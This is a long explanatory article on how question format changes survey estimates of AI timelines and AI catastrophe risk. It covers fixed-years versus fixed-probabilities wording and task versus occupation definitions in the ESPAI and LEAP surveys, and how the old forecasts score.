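# How question format and answer options shape estimates of AI timelines and AI catastrophe

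## What surveys of AI risk ask, and how to tell a format effect from a real difference

Researchers have surveyed specialists about the future of artificial intelligence since at least 2009. These surveys often ask when AI will reach some level of ability and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. AI researchers, skilled forecasters and members of the public have all answered these questions. Their answers then circulate as a single year or percentage, usually without the question that produced them.

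Forecasts of AI timelines depend heavily on the question asked. In October 2023, 2,778 AI researchers took the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). One random group estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Another random group estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their forecast reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues point out in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the two dates should be close, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

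"Format" here means everything about a question apart from its subject: the unit of the answer, the name for the event, the answer options, any examples shown beforehand, and whether people answer alone or in a group. A format effect is a change in the answers caused by one of these. A real difference is a difference in what people believe, between two groups or in one group over time. Published figures usually reflect both.

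### A belief about timing is a curve

Someone who thinks about when an event will happen usually has a range of dates in mind. They may think it unlikely within five years, a toss-up within twenty and probable within fifty. A cumulative probability curve represents these beliefs by giving, for each year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. If T is the time at which the event happens, the curve is F(t) = P(T ≤ t). It can rise or stay flat but never fall, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. It can also level off below 100%, as it does at 80% for someone who gives a 20% chance to the event never happening.

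Researchers collect only a few points on each respondent's probability curve, and they can do so in two ways. In a fixed-years question, they give a date, and the respondent estimates the probability that the event will have happened by then. In a fixed-probabilities question, they give a probability, such as 50%, and the respondent estimates the year by which the event is that likely to have happened.

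Suppose a person thinks that, for as long as a certain machine has not arrived, it has an even chance of arriving in the next twenty years. The probability that it arrives within t years is then F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/20). Asked for the probability of arrival within 10, 20 and 50 years, this person should answer 29%, 50% and 82%. Asked for the number of years until the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, they should answer about 3, 20 and 66. All six points lie on the same curve. A large group of consistent people would also give the same curve in either format, so if random halves of a group are each given one format and produce clearly different curves, the format has changed the answers.

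To fill the gaps left by each respondent's three points, Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a standard family of smooth curves, to those points and then average the curves. Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so the method can't represent the view that the event may never happen. The 2047 estimate therefore depends partly on the shape of the curve and partly on the respondents' answers.

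### The main sources

**ESPAI.** AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran this survey with collaborators in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its respondents are people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 of them, everyone from six such venues whose contact details it could find, and offered payment of $50. About 15% replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method explains that the invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, so that worried researchers would have no special reason to reply. Worried researchers may still be overrepresented, but this probably has little effect on the headline risk figure. The median estimate for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5% both in the whole sample and among respondents who had thought little or not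 at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

ESPAI respondents estimate when AI will manage particular tasks (39 of them in 2023, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems), when it will match humans at all tasks and in all occupations, and how good or bad the results will be. To keep the questionnaire short, the team shows most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so 1,714 people answered the question about all tasks and only 774 the one about all occupations. In late October 2025, AI Impacts still listed the results of the 2024 wave as "coming soon". No full report seems to have appeared since, so 2023 is apparently the newest wave with published results.

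The **Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT)**, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Over several months they estimated the chances of disaster from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, first alone and then in teams. The organisers rewarded persuasive argument as well as accuracy, but discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups on AI. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, so the final expert figures come from an unusually patient set of experts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy*, a follow-up on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, found the two groups about equally accurate. Both had underestimated AI progress, and both did much better than educated members of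 the public. That record gives little reason so far to prefer one group's long-range estimates to the other's.

**LEAP.** The same institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey, since June 2025 and plans to continue it through 2028. Its first large report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes a panel that began with more than 300 experts (computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had been keen participants in earlier studies, and the institute reweights the group's answers to match the US population.

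LEAP uses several question formats. In the fourth wave, in late 2025, panelists forecast a quantity (how many gigawatts of very large data centers would exist by 2030) and a date (the year in which three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion). The median expert gave an even chance of reaching the company milestone by the end of 2032, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, panelists estimated the probability of catastrophe by fixed years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that, supposing rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. At least one more wave followed, in June and July 2026,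 on the benefits of AI, with results in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, is a good test of whether a reader has the curve in view. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Supposing that it does happen, the experts' 25%, 50% and 75% points were 2039, 2050 and 2065. It is tempting to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050". But the 50% applies only within the 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%, and by 2065 about 60%. The curve crosses 50% somewhere in the 2050s or early 2060s. (Multiplying the medians of two separate answers is only an approximation, since they may belong to different people.)

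Opinion pollsters interview one or two thousand adults or registered voters, and mostly offer a short list of answers instead of asking for a number. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national US polls from 2026. In these polls, between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI is moving too fast, or that companies should slow down or stop. In one of the five, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of 2,140 adults answered "too fast" in late September.

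### Letting chance choose the question

Hendrix's comparison can't show how much of the spread from 55% to 77% is due to wording. CBS News and YouGov asked adults what US companies should do about the speed of AI development, and 55% chose slowing down or stopping. About a week later, Quinnipiac University offered similar options, but its options for stopping and slowing included the words "until their safety can be evaluated", and 77% chose one of them. The safety clause may account for the 22-point gap. But Quinnipiac also wrote of "powerful AI systems" where CBS wrote of research and development, the two pollsters had different respondents, and AI was heavily covered in the news that month. Any of these could also have contributed.

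A split-sample experiment can separate a format effect from a real difference in opinion. Researchers write two versions of a question and randomly assign each respondent to one of them. Random assignment spreads optimists, pessimists and careless readers about equally across both groups, so a gap too large to be chance must come from the difference between the versions. The size of gap that chance can produce depends on the sample size. If 1,000 people answer each version and about half of them pick a given option, a gap of up to about 4 percentage points can easily arise by chance.

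The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used this kind of design in 1974 to demonstrate anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have just been shown. They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of people who then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median guess was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, even though the wheel's number was plainly irrelevant to the question. Surveys about AI also contain many numbers, such as dates, probabilities and example risks, and any of them could act as an anchor.

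Grace and colleagues build split-sample experiments into the ESPAI. A random half of the respondents get fixed-years questions and the other half get fixed-probabilities questions. Each person gets the same kind throughout, to limit confusion. Respondents also get one of three versions of the question about human extinction, chosen at random.

Randomly assigning respondents to two versions of a question can show that the versions draw different answers, but not which answers are closer to the truth. If the versions differ in several ways at once, it measures only the combined effect. In the ESPAI, the question about all occupations follows a series of questions about particular jobs, while the question about all tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Random assignment shows that the differences between the two questions together affect the answers,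 but not which differences are responsible.

Without random assignment, it is much harder to tell a format effect from a real difference, even when researchers deliberately borrow a question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard event that adapted an ESPAI question on the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in the ESPAI. The paper lists several likely reasons for the gap: the audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" in a parenthesis, people ticked a band instead of writing a number, and AI had improved a lot in the more than two years between the surveys. Some of the gap may well be a format effect, but nobody knows how much.

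To detect a real change of opinion, a researcher can ask the same question at different dates. The ESPAI's 50% point for all tasks moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The wording had hardly changed, so format is unlikely to explain the shift. The 2023 survey drew respondents from six venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found similar opinions in the old and new venues. LEAP offers a stronger test because it returns to the same people. Its eighth wave repeated a question from the first about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale where 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the people and the question were the same, a change of mind is the most likely explanation.

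### The same question, nearly the same, or a different one

Even a clean split-sample result needs interpreting, and the interpretation depends on how the two versions of the question are related. Suppose a family is waiting for a builder to finish their kitchen.

One friend might ask a family how likely their kitchen is to be finished by 1 June, while another asks by which date it is as likely as not to be finished. If the family answers "1 June" to the second friend, they must answer "50%" to the first to be consistent. When two logically equivalent wordings draw different answers, the difference is a framing effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists "significant framing effects" among the limitations of expert surveys, though researchers often use the term more loosely, for any gap between answers to similar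 questions.

Suppose one friend asks a family when their kitchen will be finished, and another asks when the builder will have done every job on the list. The two questions are nearly equivalent, but the list may leave out a cupboard door, so the family could sensibly give dates a few days apart. If they said June to one friend and the following spring to the other, something besides the cupboard door would have to explain the gap. The ESPAI's questions about tasks and occupations are a similar case. Part of such a gap may reflect a real distinction that respondents see between the two events, and part may be framing, but the experiment alone cannot show how much each contributes.

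The third friend asks when the builder could finish if working on nothing else, and the family says April. The fourth asks when the builder will actually finish, and the family says August. Both answers are correct, and they conflict only if someone later records both as "the completion date". Forecasts about AI include many different questions that are mistaken for the same one. For example, the experts' date for AGI is 2050 in LEAP and 2047 in the ESPAI, but the surveys define AGI differently, so one date doesn't confirm the other. LEAP's definition covers only non-physical work, requires an AI system to beat a strong professional on 90% of the tasks in each such occupation, and allows it to cost up to five times as much as human labor. The ESPAI's covers every task, including physical ones, and requires the machine to be cheaper than the worker. The LEAP date also assumes that AGI arrives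 before 2100.

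## Asking for a year or asking for a probability

Respondents answer fixed-years questions with percentages and fixed-probabilities questions with years, and the two formats have produced different curves in every ESPAI wave with published results. People who answer in percentages put advanced AI later than people who answer in years, and in 2023 the difference for HLMI was a factor of two.

### The two wordings

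Everyone who got the HLMI question in the 2022 survey read the same definition and instructions. A random half then read "How many years until you expect:" with blanks for a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI existing. The other half read "How likely is it that HLMI exists:" with blanks for 10, 20 and 40 years (questionnaire in AI Impacts, 2022).

The 40 years in the HLMI question came from a typo, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), and later waves of the survey kept it. The questions about occupations and narrower tasks use 10, 20 and 50 years.

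The two formats also differ slightly in wording, which matters for explaining the results. In the questions about occupations and narrow tasks, people who answer in years see the percentages labelled "small chance (10%)", "even chance (50%)" and "high chance (90%)", while people who answer in percentages see only the dates. The HLMI question has no such phrases in either format. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* has the full text.

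### What people answered

The survey team's published curves pool both formats, so the headline figures don't show the gap between them. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, returned to the raw 2023 answers. Respondents asked for a number of years gave medians of 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for a 50% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance. Those asked for a probability gave medians of 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40.

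Researchers asked for a year gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while those asked for a probability gave it 30% over the same period. The second group's answers put the 50% date 40 years away, and their 10% date was also twice as far off, at 10 years instead of 5. The two groups were random halves of one population, so the inconsistency is between groups, and no single researcher contradicted themselves.

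The gap between the two formats is modest compared with the disagreement within each half. The middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years for the even-chance date and from 4% to 75% for the chance within 20 years.

| Event | Wave | Median years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Median chance within 10, 20 and 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2016 | 15, 40, 100 | 1%, 10%, 30% (last date: 40 years) |
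| HLMI | 2023 | 5, 20, 50 | 10%, 30%, 50% (last date: 40 years) |
| FAOL | 2016 | 50, 90, 200 | 0%, 0.01%, 3% |
| FAOL | 2023 | 40, 70, 100 | 0%, 2%, 10% |
| Retail salesperson | 2016 | 5, 13.5, 20 | 30%, 60%, 91.5% |

The 2016 rows come from AI Impacts and the 2023 rows from Adamczewski. In 2016 the two formats could be compared directly at 40 years, where the answers were 50% and 30%. In 2023 the answers were the same, but at 20 years. Researchers' forecast time to HLMI had halved, while the gap between the formats had not changed.

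For FAOL, the version of the question about all occupations, the conflict between the two formats in 2023 is weaker than it looks. The answers in years reach 10% at 40 years, and the answers in percentages reach 10% at 50. One curve could just about pass through all six medians, but it would have to stay flat for the decade in between, which would be an odd belief to hold. A straight line between the 10% date (40 years) and the 50% date (70 years) gives about 23% at 50 years, more than twice the median answer in percentages. The percentages also stop at 50 years, 20 years before the 50% date, so the data don't show how far apart the formats would be at the middle of the curve.

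Most respondents expect AI to master the job of retail salesperson fairly soon, so the gap between the two question formats appears at high probabilities. In 2016, respondents asked for years gave a median of 20 years for a 90% chance, while those asked for probabilities gave a median of 60% for 20 years ahead. In 2023, half of those asked for probabilities gave 50% or less for 20 years ahead, but about 85% of those asked for years expected a 50% chance within 20 years. For 50 years ahead, the median among those asked for probabilities was 90%, but about 85% of those asked for years expected a 90% chance in less than 50 years.

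### How steady the effect is

Before the first survey went out, its designers tested the questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. For most events, those workers also gave later forecasts when they answered in percentages rather than years, so the effect isn't limited to specialists. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) then reported the same effect among machine-learning researchers in all its prediction questions.

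They also used a regression to estimate the size of this effect for HLMI, separating it from the effects of gender, citations, seniority and region. With those factors held constant, answering in years shortened the estimated time to HLMI by about 29%. (The coefficient was −0.34 on the logarithm of the number of years, and e^−0.34 is about 0.71.) The result is barely statistically significant by the usual threshold (p = .044), and the margin of error runs from a reduction of about half to almost none. Region made a much larger difference. Researchers who had been undergraduates in North America gave dates nearly three times as far away as those who had been undergraduates in Asia.

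AI Impacts' *Chance date bias*, a short page about the 2016 results, calls the evidence for the bias "modest", says the group had not seen it elsewhere, and leaves open which format is more reliable. The evidence is better now, because Grace and colleagues found in both 2022 and 2023 that forecasts were systematically later when people were asked for probabilities. In 2023 they fitted a separate pooled curve for each format, and the HLMI curve reached 50% after 17 years for answers given as years and after 34 for answers given as probabilities. Even 34 years was shorter than the 37 years of the combined 2022 forecast, so a change of format could not explain all of the move towards earlier dates between the two surveys.

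Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, checked the tasks individually and was not convinced. He took ten narrow tasks for which the 2016 answers in both formats include a figure for 10 years. The percentages implied later dates than the year answers for five tasks, the same date for three and earlier dates for two. For a song good enough for the US Top 40, the median even-chance date was 10 years away, but people asked for the chance within 10 years said 27.5%. One of the five looks like a mistake. For transcribing speech, AI Impacts' medians are an even chance at 10 years and a 65% chance within 10 years, so the percentages imply an earlier date. With that corrected, the split is four later, three the same and three earlier, which shows no pattern.

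But Levermore's sample is small and comes from one part of the curve. In nine of its ten tasks, the median date for a 50% chance is 10 years away. AI Impacts' tables allow 36 such comparisons across the 32 tasks, one for each median answer in years that is exactly 10, 20 or 50. The percentages imply a later date in 24 of them, the same date in 6 and an earlier date in 6. At the 50% points they imply a later date in only 8 of 17, much as in Levermore's sample. At the 90% points they do so in 14 of 16, and the differences are often large. The median person answering in years thought AI would have a 90% chance of handling telephone banking within 10 years, while the median person answering in percentages put the chance at 40%. For folding laundry the figures were 90% and 55%.

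Each task had only 24 to 52 respondents, split between the two formats, so any single comparison is noisy. The pattern across the table is more reliable. For narrow tasks, the two formats mostly give similar dates for a 50% chance but different estimates of how soon near-certainty follows. For HLMI, the 50% dates differ too.

### Why the formats disagree

No published experiment isolates the cause. The candidates do make different predictions, however, and the medians are enough to weaken several of them.

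Anchoring could affect answers in both formats, because both show the respondent numbers. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may take the list as a hint about the sensible horizon and spread their percentages across it. Someone who sees 10%, 50% and 90% may assume that HLMI is nearly certain to arrive eventually and look for a date that fits. Anchoring probably has some effect, but if it mainly determined the answers, they should have changed little between 2016 and 2023, since the questions used the same numbers. Over that period, the median chance of HLMI within 20 years tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the number of years until an even chance of HLMI fell by half. A proper test would give random groups different lists, such as 5, 15 and 30 years or 20, 40 and 80, and check whether their curves still agree.

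Another possible explanation is that people choose the ends of the percentage scale, as many ESPAI respondents did. At least half gave FAOL a chance of exactly 0% within 10 years, and more than a quarter gave retail salesperson exactly 100% within 50 years. Someone who thinks the chance is one in two hundred may well type 0. That can explain why the FAOL medians are at the bottom of the scale, but not the HLMI gap. A median doesn't depend on how extreme the lowest and highest answers are, so changing every 0% to 2% would leave the HLMI medians of 10%, 30% and 50% the same. The habit can also make forecasts earlier, when people answer 100%.

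Respondents also round their answers. The median even-chance date is exactly 10 years for 15 of the 32 narrow tasks, and researchers probably didn't think that writing simple Python code and running a 5-kilometre race on robot legs were exactly equally far away. Rounding doesn't consistently raise or lower estimates, and it can't turn 20 years into 40, but it can hide a shift of a few years between formats if people who think 8 years and people who think 13 both write 10. This may partly explain why Levermore found so many ties.

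Many respondents gave distant years, which is evidence against one possible explanation for the gap between the two formats, that people are reluctant to write such years down. "In 150 years" may feel like a strange thing for an engineer to predict, whereas 5% within 50 years feels cautious. But for FAOL in 2023, 15% of those answering in years put the even-chance date 200 or more years off, and a few wrote figures so large that the mean was about 784,000 years. Outside the ESPAI, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a survey that used both formats. Members of the public guessed what year other members of the public would give, and the median guess was 2050, the mean was 2118 and the standard deviation was 433 years. The gap also appears for telephone banking, where nobody needed to give a distant year.

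Those enormous numbers may point to a better explanation, which is that a fixed-probabilities question doesn't let people answer "maybe never". Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI never arrives has no true answer for the 90% line, because their probability of arrival never exceeds 70%. They can write a million years, or they can write the date by which they expect to know whether HLMI will arrive. The second choice makes the fixed-probabilities answers earlier. The same person can answer every line of the fixed-years question honestly. This would mostly affect the 90% line, and would affect the 50% line only among people who think "never" is more likely than not, so it explains the large gaps at the top of the curve better than it explains the doubling of the HLMI even-chance date.

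The phrases beside the percentages push answers in the same direction. "High chance" is looser than 90%, so a respondent who reads the words and skips the number may give the date by which they would call the event likely, perhaps 75%. That would also produce gaps concentrated at the 90% points of the task questions. The phrases can't fully explain the gap, because it also appears in the HLMI question, which lacks them.

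Psychologists have compared the two formats on other subjects, often general-knowledge quantities with a known answer. They have found most consistently that people who supply the values themselves give ranges that are too narrow. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, asked people for low and high estimates of quantities such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight, and some of the ranges were only 40% as wide as they should have been. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found that the overconfidence almost vanished when people judged how likely a given range was to contain the answer instead of giving their own range.

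Applied to AI, this predicts that people who answer in years will put their dates too close together, with the 10% date too late and the 90% date too early. Answers about narrow tasks fit this pattern at the top end, but answers about HLMI don't. In 2023, the HLMI answers in years reached a 10% chance at 5 years and a 50% chance at 20, while the answers in percentages reached those levels at 10 and 40 years. Both formats took four times as long to reach 50% as to reach 10%, so the answers in years were no more crowded, at least up to the 50% point. They put both dates half as far away, which narrow ranges do not explain.

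The gap for narrow tasks has a few decent explanations, which may all be partly right, but the gap for HLMI has none that fits well. Adamczewski mentions a reading that would make finding a cause less urgent. When answers are this sensitive to the question, it may be more accurate to call expert opinion unstable or undefined than to say that experts disagree. Most AI researchers presumably don't already have a probability curve for HLMI, and make one up when someone asks, using whatever the question supplies.

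### Which format is better

Grace and colleagues say they do not know whether one format is more accurate, and they weight the two equally in their headline figures. They also treat the gap as evidence against the forecasts' accuracy in general, since a forecast that shifts this much with a seemingly unimportant change in the question is unlikely to predict the date well.

Evidence from outside AI is mixed. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) found a slight but consistent advantage for fixing a value and asking for its probability. Answers in this format were somewhat more accurate and less often out of order, and most participants preferred it. For AI surveys, that would favour asking how probable an event is by a given year.

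A newer and much larger study, *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* by Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, favours the other format. The researchers recruited 1,147 people online for a series of surveys, five of which consisted of forecasting tasks. A typical question was about the exchange rate between the dollar and the ruble on a particular day in 2024. In the quantile format, which corresponds to the ESPAI's fixed-probabilities question, people typed the values they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. In the probability format, they divided 100 points among five ranges, such as "less than 80" and "80 to 85". The order of the question sets was random, and everyone got two of the sets in both formats, once at the start and once at the end.

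The quantile format identified good forecasters much better than the probability format. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first forecasting survey and in the last was .58 for quantile questions and .26 for probability questions. The three surveys in between predicted 66% of the variation in quantile accuracy in those two surveys, but only 17% of the variation in probability accuracy. Six quantile questions were enough to give a passable measure of skill.

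People also found the quantile format harder. Some typed their five values in reverse order, and some typed numbers that rose and then fell, like the outline of a bell curve. Neither makes sense, because the 95th percentile can't be lower than the 50th. The abstract of *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* reports that errors and signs of confusion were more common in that format.

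Zhu and colleagues measured reliability, meaning whether the same people come out on top each time, so their result doesn't show that AI surveys should ask for years. If answering in years makes everybody's date for HLMI 30% too early, the ranking of forecasters stays the same and no reliability statistic will reveal the error. Some of the advantage also comes from the scoring. In their simulations, when an outcome landed where most people expected it, the scores for probability answers bunched together, so differences in skill were hard to see. When it landed far away, only a poor forecaster who had put extreme probabilities there could get a perfect score. That is a good reason to use quantiles when hiring forecasters, but it is little evidence about which format gives the more accurate average. Exchange rates also have a record of past values and resolve within months, unlike HLMI.

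The LEAP panel's 2050 date for AGI also came from a question that asked for a year. If the ESPAI effect carries over, the same panelists' answers would have implied a later date had they been asked for percentages. LEAP's separate question about whether AGI will arrive before 2100 removes one of the problems, because panelists who doubt that it will can say so.

### Scoring the old forecasts

Waiting for the forecast dates to pass would settle which format is more accurate. In February 2023, Levermore checked the 2016 forecasts for narrow tasks, but only those given as years. The earliest date in the fixed-years questions was ten years after the forecasts and had not yet arrived.

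Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, compared with about 9 implied by the median forecasts. The forecasts got a Brier score of 0.21. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. When Levermore made every forecast date 1.5 times further off, the score worsened to 0.27, and when Levermore made every date 1.5 times closer, it worsened to 0.29.

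The stretched version is a crude stand-in for answers given as probabilities, since the 2016 regression put those answers about 1.4 times later for HLMI. If we accept that stand-in, answers given in years did better, but the evidence is thin. The scoring gave each forecast the last probability whose date had passed, so a task with a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10 counted as 10% in year six. The stretch also applied equally to the whole curve, while the real gap for narrow tasks is mostly at the high probabilities.

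The ten-year periods covered by the 2016 answers ended in May and June 2026, but nobody seems to have published separate accuracy scores for the two question formats. The medians give a rough estimate of how many of the 32 milestones each format predicted by then. Adding up the median probabilities for "within 10 years" gives about 13. Doing the same for the answers in years, using straight lines between the dates people gave to estimate the ten-year probabilities, gives about 18.

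Levermore's list already marked 10 tasks as met in early 2023. AI systems can now do at least four that it marked as unmet: write a high-school history essay that would earn high grades, translate as well as a fluent amateur, read a text aloud as well as a voice actor, and match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition. That makes at least 14, and several more are arguable. On this informal tally, the answers in years were probably more accurate for narrow tasks. For the Putnam, the estimates in both formats were far too late. People answering in percentages gave it a 5% chance within ten years, and people answering in years put the date with a 50% chance 35 years away.

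Even a careful count would not settle which format gives better forecasts. The 32 milestones are far from independent tests, because many were reached through the same advance in large neural networks. Whichever format yields earlier dates will also look better after a decade of fast progress and worse after a slow one, regardless of its merits. Forecasts of HLMI, where the gap between formats is widest and hardest to explain, cannot be scored yet, and the first ten-year answers from the 2022 and 2023 waves cannot be checked until 2032 and 2033.

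## Tasks or occupations: naming the milestone

In the 2023 ESPAI, asking for probabilities instead of years doubled the forecast time to HLMI. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made a much larger difference, with the combined forecast reaching a 50% chance after 93 years instead of 24.

HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines "to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people do. Under both definitions, respondents should ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and should "think feasibility, not adoption".

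If machines can do every task, they can do every job, because jobs consist of tasks. A nurse's job, for example, includes taking blood, reading charts and calming patients. HLMI therefore seems to imply FAOL. (The FAOL definition refers to an occupation as "the task".) The reverse need not hold, because some tasks may belong to no occupation. So at any date t, a consistent person should give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI, F_FAOL(t) ≥ F_HLMI(t), but researchers as a group give FAOL a lower probability.

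### The gap in three waves

The table shows the pooled dates from the ESPAI preprint by Grace and colleagues.

| Wave | HLMI, 10% and 50% | FAOL, 10% and 50% | Gap at 50% | Respondents (HLMI, FAOL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025, 2061 | 2036, 2138 | 77 years | 259, 97 |
| 2022 | 2029, 2060 | 2050, 2164 | 104 years | 461, 202 |
| 2023 | 2027, 2047 | 2037, 2116 | 69 years | 1,714, 774 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier by 2023. The date for FAOL moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier, the second time in only about fourteen months. (The journal version of the paper gives 2136 for FAOL in 2016, which changes little.)

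The gap is just as clear in the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulated, so curve fitting did not create it. Among 2023 respondents who answered in years, about 85% put the date by which FAOL had a 50% chance at or after the median date for HLMI.

Curve fitting probably contributes to the swings in the FAOL date. Respondents who answer in percentages give no estimate beyond 50 years, so for them the 2116 date is an extrapolation. By the ESPAI team's method, the FAOL curve passes 20% in 2051 but does not reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski also found that the probabilities of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, taken from each person's fitted curve, form one large cluster near zero and another near certainty. Opinion on HLMI is not split this way. An average that falls between two such clusters can move by decades when a modest number of people switch from one to the other.

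### What could explain it

Only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL respondents could allow for a war or a collapse that stops research. If this difference explained the gap, both dates could be right, with 2047 assuming that science continues without major disruption and 2116 allowing for the chance that it doesn't.

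Among researchers who answered in percentages, the mean chance within 10 years was 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL. If the two events are the same and the gap reflects only expected disruption to science, these researchers would have to see about a one-in-three chance (6.0 / 18.3) of science continuing until the machines arrive, and roughly a two-thirds chance of serious disruption within a decade. At 20 years the means are 34.7% and 12.3%, and the ratio is still about a third, so they would have to expect almost all of the disruption in the first ten years.

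Hardly anyone believes that, and the FAOL respondents' other answers contradict it. They also estimated when machines could replace a retail salesperson, again without the instruction, and their median estimate was a 90% chance within 50 years. The instruction may explain a few years of the gap, but it can't explain most of it.

Before the FAOL question, respondents estimate when machines could take over the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated and estimate when that could happen. Someone who has just written "100 years" for that occupation is unlikely to write "30 years" for all occupations. The HLMI question doesn't require respondents to think of the hardest task. If this explains the gap, the FAOL forecast of 2116 may be the more considered one, though focusing on the hardest case could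 also make people's estimates too late.

The 2016 results show that the gap opens before anyone reaches the words "full automation of labor". Grace and colleagues broke that survey down by where respondents had been undergraduates. North Americans put an even chance of HLMI 74 years away and an even chance of automating the job of AI researcher 124 years away. For Asians the figures were 30 and 109. A single job was thus later than "every task" by at least fifty years. (The Asian group also put all occupations at 104 years, five years before one of those occupations. The number of people behind these figures was small.)

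So the label for the final milestone does not fully explain the result. Thinking through particular jobs may have changed respondents' answers, but the result is equally consistent with a belief that jobs really are harder to automate than tasks.

Extra material before a question doesn't always change the answers. In 2023 the ESPAI team gave a random group of respondents a definition of AI safety research with an added example about reducing bias in AI models, then asked how much society should prioritise such research. Their answers were practically identical to those of respondents who didn't see the example (p = .564, with 1,329 respondents). But choosing a point on a scale from "much less" to "much more" is far easier than dating an event decades away, and adding one example to a list is a much smaller change than asking a series of questions first.

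The gap may reflect a real difference between tasks and jobs. Respondents may think of a task as short and well specified, and of a job as including the parts nobody writes down: noticing what needs doing, taking responsibility for the result, and keeping a project going for years. On this reading, the 2047 date for tasks describes an extremely capable tool, and the 2116 date for jobs describes a replacement worker. The later date would then matter more to anyone worried about mass unemployment or AI systems running companies. This reading would also mean that researchers, strangely, expect about seventy years in which machines beat people at every task but still can't do some jobs.

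Some evidence suggests that respondents don't take "every task" literally. In 2023 they put solving a long-standing unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away, three years later than HLMI. Mostly different people answered the two questions, and some may have thought that a problem no human has solved falls outside the work of "human workers". Still, a group that took the phrase literally would probably not have put HLMI first.

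When they tested the questions, Grace and colleagues got the impression that some people count physical work as part of an occupation but not as part of a task. The written answers about the last occupation to go give this little support. The commonest category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts, sports and media with 39. If hands were the obstacle, construction and repair ought to rank high, but neither made the top five. (Respondents may have been flattering their own profession.)

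Testing also suggested that some people read FAOL as requiring employers to adopt the machines, despite the instruction. The misreading would be understandable, since the team's 2016 paper described the question as one that "emphasized consequences for employment". If some respondents did read it that way, the 2116 estimate is partly a forecast about employers, unions and law.

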